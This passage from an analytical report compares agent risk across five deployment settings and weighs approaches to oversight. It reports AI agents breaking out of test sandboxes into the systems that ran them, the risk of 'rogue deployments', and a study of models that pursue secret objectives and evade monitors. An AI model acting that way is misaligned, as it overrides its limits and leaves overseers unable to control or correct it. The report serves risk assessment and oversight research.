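| Fully autonomously | 59 | 26 | 33 | 30 |

Excluding researchers' findings, most events in every group did harm, and the share no longer rises with autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares of events that did harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. This does not show that human approval is useless. The registry has only two field events with human approval, which could mean that approval works, that few agents run that way, or that nobody reports actions that a person refused.

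The registry is more informative about causes. Of its 336 events, 81 were harmful. Attackers were involved in 44 of those, and 34 happened without an attacker triggering them, so estimates of p should include both ordinary error and attack. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

Other databases also count incidents but not the actions that went well, so they can't be used to calculate the rate of incidents per action. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, while fields such as customer service and finance each account for no more than a few per cent. Coding would therefore produce more than ten times as many incidents as customer service even if every call were equally risky.

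Reporting is also very uneven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harmful event must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and judged to be within scope. Because losses compound, a setting where 80% of incidents pass each filter would have 26% of them in the database, while a setting where 50% pass each filter would have fewer than 2%. With the same number of real incidents, the first setting would look about 17 times as dangerous.

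Several of these biases bear directly on the five settings:

- Dramatic harm to a consumer who complains in English is likely to get in, which favours support failures and deleted databases.
- Professional developers often cannot share transcripts for reasons of confidentiality, as *Scheming in the wild* (2026) points out. The study collected reports of agents acting deceptively from posts on X, and concludes that nobody can determine the true rate without AI companies' monitoring data.
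- Databases contain only what people make public or submit voluntarily, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Research inside AI companies was almost invisible until OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts.
- Media coverage overrepresents large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes of its own sample of 1,901 incidents.

Trends in reported incidents are no more reliable than totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that growing public attention to AI increases reports to the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and the press. As AI becomes routine, individual failures may attract less coverage. The figures AI companies publish partly reflect how much they invest in detection, so when a company starts looking harder for incidents, its record will appear to get worse.

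A single entry in the OECD's incident monitor can obscure a lot. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* counts break-ins at three organisations as one incident. The entry's AI-generated labels give the system's task as "event/anomaly detection", though Claude was attacking computers. Someone searching these labels for research agents that escaped a test would probably miss the case. The OECD says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

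Databases can therefore show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how. They cannot rank the five settings by risk.

### A rough order for serious incidents

The formula requires a value of p for each setting, but only partial data exist. TikTok's figures imply that about 2.4% of its automated removals are wrong. Anthropic's first review found six break-ins in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 23,500. The units differ, since one is a removal and the other a long run, but the more common error is also the less serious one. A wrongful removal takes down someone's video until an appeal succeeds, while a break-in compromises a company that had nothing to do with the test.

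The table ranks settings roughly by how likely they are to produce a serious incident. Each row is a judgement based on this fragmentary evidence and the known cases.

| Order | Setting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live infrastructure, including coding agents that can reach it | Many companies, few working caps, and one command can do all the damage |
| 2 | Research inside AI companies | Highly capable agents and almost no human review during runs, but few companies |
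| 3 | Changes to user accounts | One shared fault can expose thousands of people before anyone notices |
| 4 | Coding that stays in the workspace | Very many actions, but most harm affects one developer or project |
| 5 | Trading within tested limits | Very many actions, but the limits cap the loss |

Infrastructure ranks first because so many organisations give agents access to live systems. The chance of a serious incident at any one of them may be small, but if 10,000 companies each have a one in 1,000 chance per year, we should expect about ten a year. Research involves far fewer companies, but the chance of a serious incident at each may be much higher. An agent that trades cryptocurrency without a tested limit belongs near the top of the ranking.

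The order is a poor guide to the size of the worst case. A conventional trading fault has already cost one firm $460 million, and a fault in a large cloud provider's systems could cost its customers much more. Refunds and content removals probably produce the most errors of any setting, but few of those errors are serious individually.

### What a loss of control needs beyond an error

Counting errors is little help in assessing loss of control, because a loss of control continues after the first harmful action, while an error such as a mistaken command that wipes a database can be over in seconds.

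Four conditions make it more likely that an error becomes a loss of control:

1. **Persistence.** The agent runs for a long time, or can restart its work after someone interrupts it, for example through notes it has left for other agents.
2. **Capability.** It can find another route when a person or a control blocks the first.
3. **Reach.** It has access to other systems, to credentials, or to the monitoring that is supposed to watch it.
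4. **Slow detection.** It has time to use the other three before a responsible person finds out.

The risk of a serious incident also depends on whether the agent is inclined to act against its operators, which is determined more by the model and its training than by the setting. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 29 tasks to try to measure a model's misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring. They multiply the three scores on the idea that all three must be present, so a very capable model with almost no misaligned motive still gets a low score.

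To test the score, Huang and colleagues ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases, such as ones in which agents secretly pursued a second objective or cooperated to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. A model's overall score correlated with its average failure rate at 0.84. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability, but Gemini failed more often, and the researchers attribute this to its greater ability to evade monitoring.

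This is good evidence that capability alone is a poor guide to the risk, but weaker evidence that the score would predict a real loss of control. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.54 and 0.95, and for individual scenarios the correlation was lower, at 0.57. The simulations also test the same traits as the score, and the monitor, GPT-4.1, was much weaker than current monitors.

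Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, focus on where a system is deployed, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do, because they think researchers understand models' capabilities and propensities too poorly to rely on them. Their examples of high-stakes settings are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. Two of these closely match the settings compared here.

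In the table below, 1 means a condition is mostly absent and 3 means it is strongly present. The scores are judgements based on the cases and products described for each setting.

| Setting | Persistence | Capability | Reach | Slow detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside AI companies | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Infrastructure | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| Coding | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
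| Support and user accounts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Trading | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the order of the settings is meaningful, since a setting that scores 36 isn't three times as dangerous as one that scores 12. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them gives the same order.

Research settings score highest on every condition. Research agents run for days and use unreleased models, and in July 2026 agents got into the infrastructure that ran them. Detection took days to months. Infrastructure agents also run around the clock and may control logs, accounts and servers, but an outage usually alerts someone. Cloud providers' agents vary in ability, and many can use only a fixed set of operations.

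Coding agents are at least as capable, but most sessions are short and users usually notice damage immediately. A coding agent that finds a powerful access token scores closer to the infrastructure row. Support agents can make mistakes for weeks without anyone noticing, but each conversation normally ends by itself and their tools give them little access beyond customer accounts. Trading scores lowest because most trading programs are narrow and regulated firms must be able to shut them off. A language-model agent that holds its own cryptocurrency would score higher on both capability and reach.

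An independent assessment supports the top row. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make one hard to shut down, but METR expected this to become considerably easier for them in the coming months.

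The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later partly fits this description. OpenAI had authorised the runs but not the attack. Staff could still end the runs once they decided to, which is consistent with METR's judgement that such a deployment would not be robust.

METR acknowledges that the arrangement had limits. Companies could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, and could remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, partly to preserve its working relationships. These limits would tend to make the published account more favourable than the reality.

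The gap between research and other settings may now be smaller than the table suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic have added faster alerts and automatic blocking since the summer, and AI companies have unusually expert staff and control the computers the agents run on. But research teams get the newest models first, before anyone has much experience of how they fail.

### How much supervision is enough

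Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. It opposes rules requiring approval of each step because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* recommends letting the user review and edit the whole plan first, then step in during the work if necessary.

The low catch rate for single approvals supports this view. *Approval is not oversight*, a post from the software vendor Unless, goes further and describes action-by-action approvals as a queue that people learn to clear. The vendor prefers limits that the software enforces. But being able to intervene only helps if somebody notices a problem in time. In Anthropic's own incidents, staff could have stopped the runs at any moment but did not know there was a reason to.

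Anthropic also acknowledges that its evidence comes mostly from software engineering, where people can test an agent's output before using it. In law, medicine or finance, checking the work may take as much expertise as doing it. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They compare the possible benefits and harms of five levels of agent, from a program in which the model has no effect on what happens next to one that writes and runs new code. They find that risks to people grow as users give up control, that safety is the greatest concern, and that an error at one step can compound at the next. They argue against developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined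 constraints, because such systems could override human control, and prefer semi-autonomous agents that leave some control with people.

What the proposal would prohibit depends on how "beyond predefined constraints" is read, because ordinary coding agents routinely write and run new code. If a sandbox counts as a constraint, the proposal permits most of these agents, and safety depends on whether the sandbox holds. Otherwise, it would rule out products that millions of people use. Mitchell and colleagues rely on the research literature and product descriptions, not incident rates, and Kumar and colleagues' data can neither confirm nor refute their argument. The summer's incidents give it some support, because agents that were free to run code got past their limits.

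Feng and colleagues take a position between these two, treating autonomy as a design choice. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed, matches oversight to risk. People make decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, they may monitor the agent, check its work in batches or use AI to help them. Shutdown controls should sit outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't tamper with them. Operators can relax approval requirements if an agent proves reliable.

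This approach makes the best use of limited human attention. A person would review the database agent's deletions, and the payment agent's capped payments would go through without review. Its weak point is letting agents earn autonomy through a good record. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 actions is harmful, a company would need to see about 30,000 actions in a row without a harmful one. Few infrastructure teams will collect that many for each kind of action, and the record only partly carries over to a new version of the model.

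The Consensus's guidance on agents also covers only agents that malfunction, are compromised or are misused. It sets aside agents that work exactly as built but effectively pursue the wrong goals. Matching oversight to risk therefore works better against ordinary incidents than against a loss of control, in which an agent might present a dangerous step as routine. A record of good behaviour is also weaker evidence if the agent can tell when people are watching.

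The three positions differ less on approvals than on what should replace them. Anthropic relies on people being able to intervene, Mitchell and colleagues on limiting what the agent can do, and the Singapore Consensus on choosing the right moments to ask. In research inside AI companies, human intervention failed because alerts came late or staff misread them, and sandboxes failed too. The case for tight limits is therefore strongest in such research and in infrastructure, where intervening afterwards may not undo the damage.

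### What forecasters expect

Published forecasts mostly concern much larger events than a deleted database:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site (October 2025) | AI malfunction causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus (October 2025) | AI malfunction causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032 | 40% |
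| Experts | AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% |
| Experts | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 2% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Human extinction within the next few decades | 25% |

The last three figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel question about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, so these figures can't be compared with those from Metaculus.

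The first Metaculus figure, 80% by the end of 2031, is the most relevant to serious incidents. If the risk were constant, that would mean a chance of roughly 23% each year. The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was large enough to meet the $1 billion damage threshold, but thieves caused the loss, not a malfunction. The 40% figure looks high beside the 80% figure, since its $200 billion threshold is 200 times as large.

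*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the US Defense Department. The result shows that some people in government are concerned about loss of control, but officials have no obvious advantage in forecasting it.

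Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. This is a reason to raise incident forecasts that assume slow progress in capability, but it is unclear by how much, because better AI also helps defenders. None of the forecasts above gives separate estimates for the five settings.

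### What would change the estimate

Some fairly ordinary evidence could reorder the settings:

- If planted errors showed that engineers catch 90% of harmful infrastructure commands, approval would prevent most incidents there, and companies that require it could move well down the order.
- If cloud providers published the number of changes their agents make and the share that cause damage, infrastructure would have a real value of p. A rate below one in a million would suggest that the known deletions are rare accidents that attracted attention.
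- METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026. A finding that staff reliably stop unauthorised agents within an hour would lower the estimate for research, and a finding that agents could keep a deployment going despite a serious attempt to remove it would raise it sharply.
- An agent that kept working after its operator tried to stop it, in an ordinary company's cloud systems, would show that the conditions for a loss of control are no longer concentrated in AI companies.
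- A broker whose tested loss limit failed while an agent was trading would undermine the main reason for ranking trading last.

Mandatory reporting may help with some of these problems. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes draft rules that would also require them to report the chain of events and the root cause. Such reports would reduce the bias towards dramatic public failures, but they would not include the number of actions that went well, which regulators would have to request separately.
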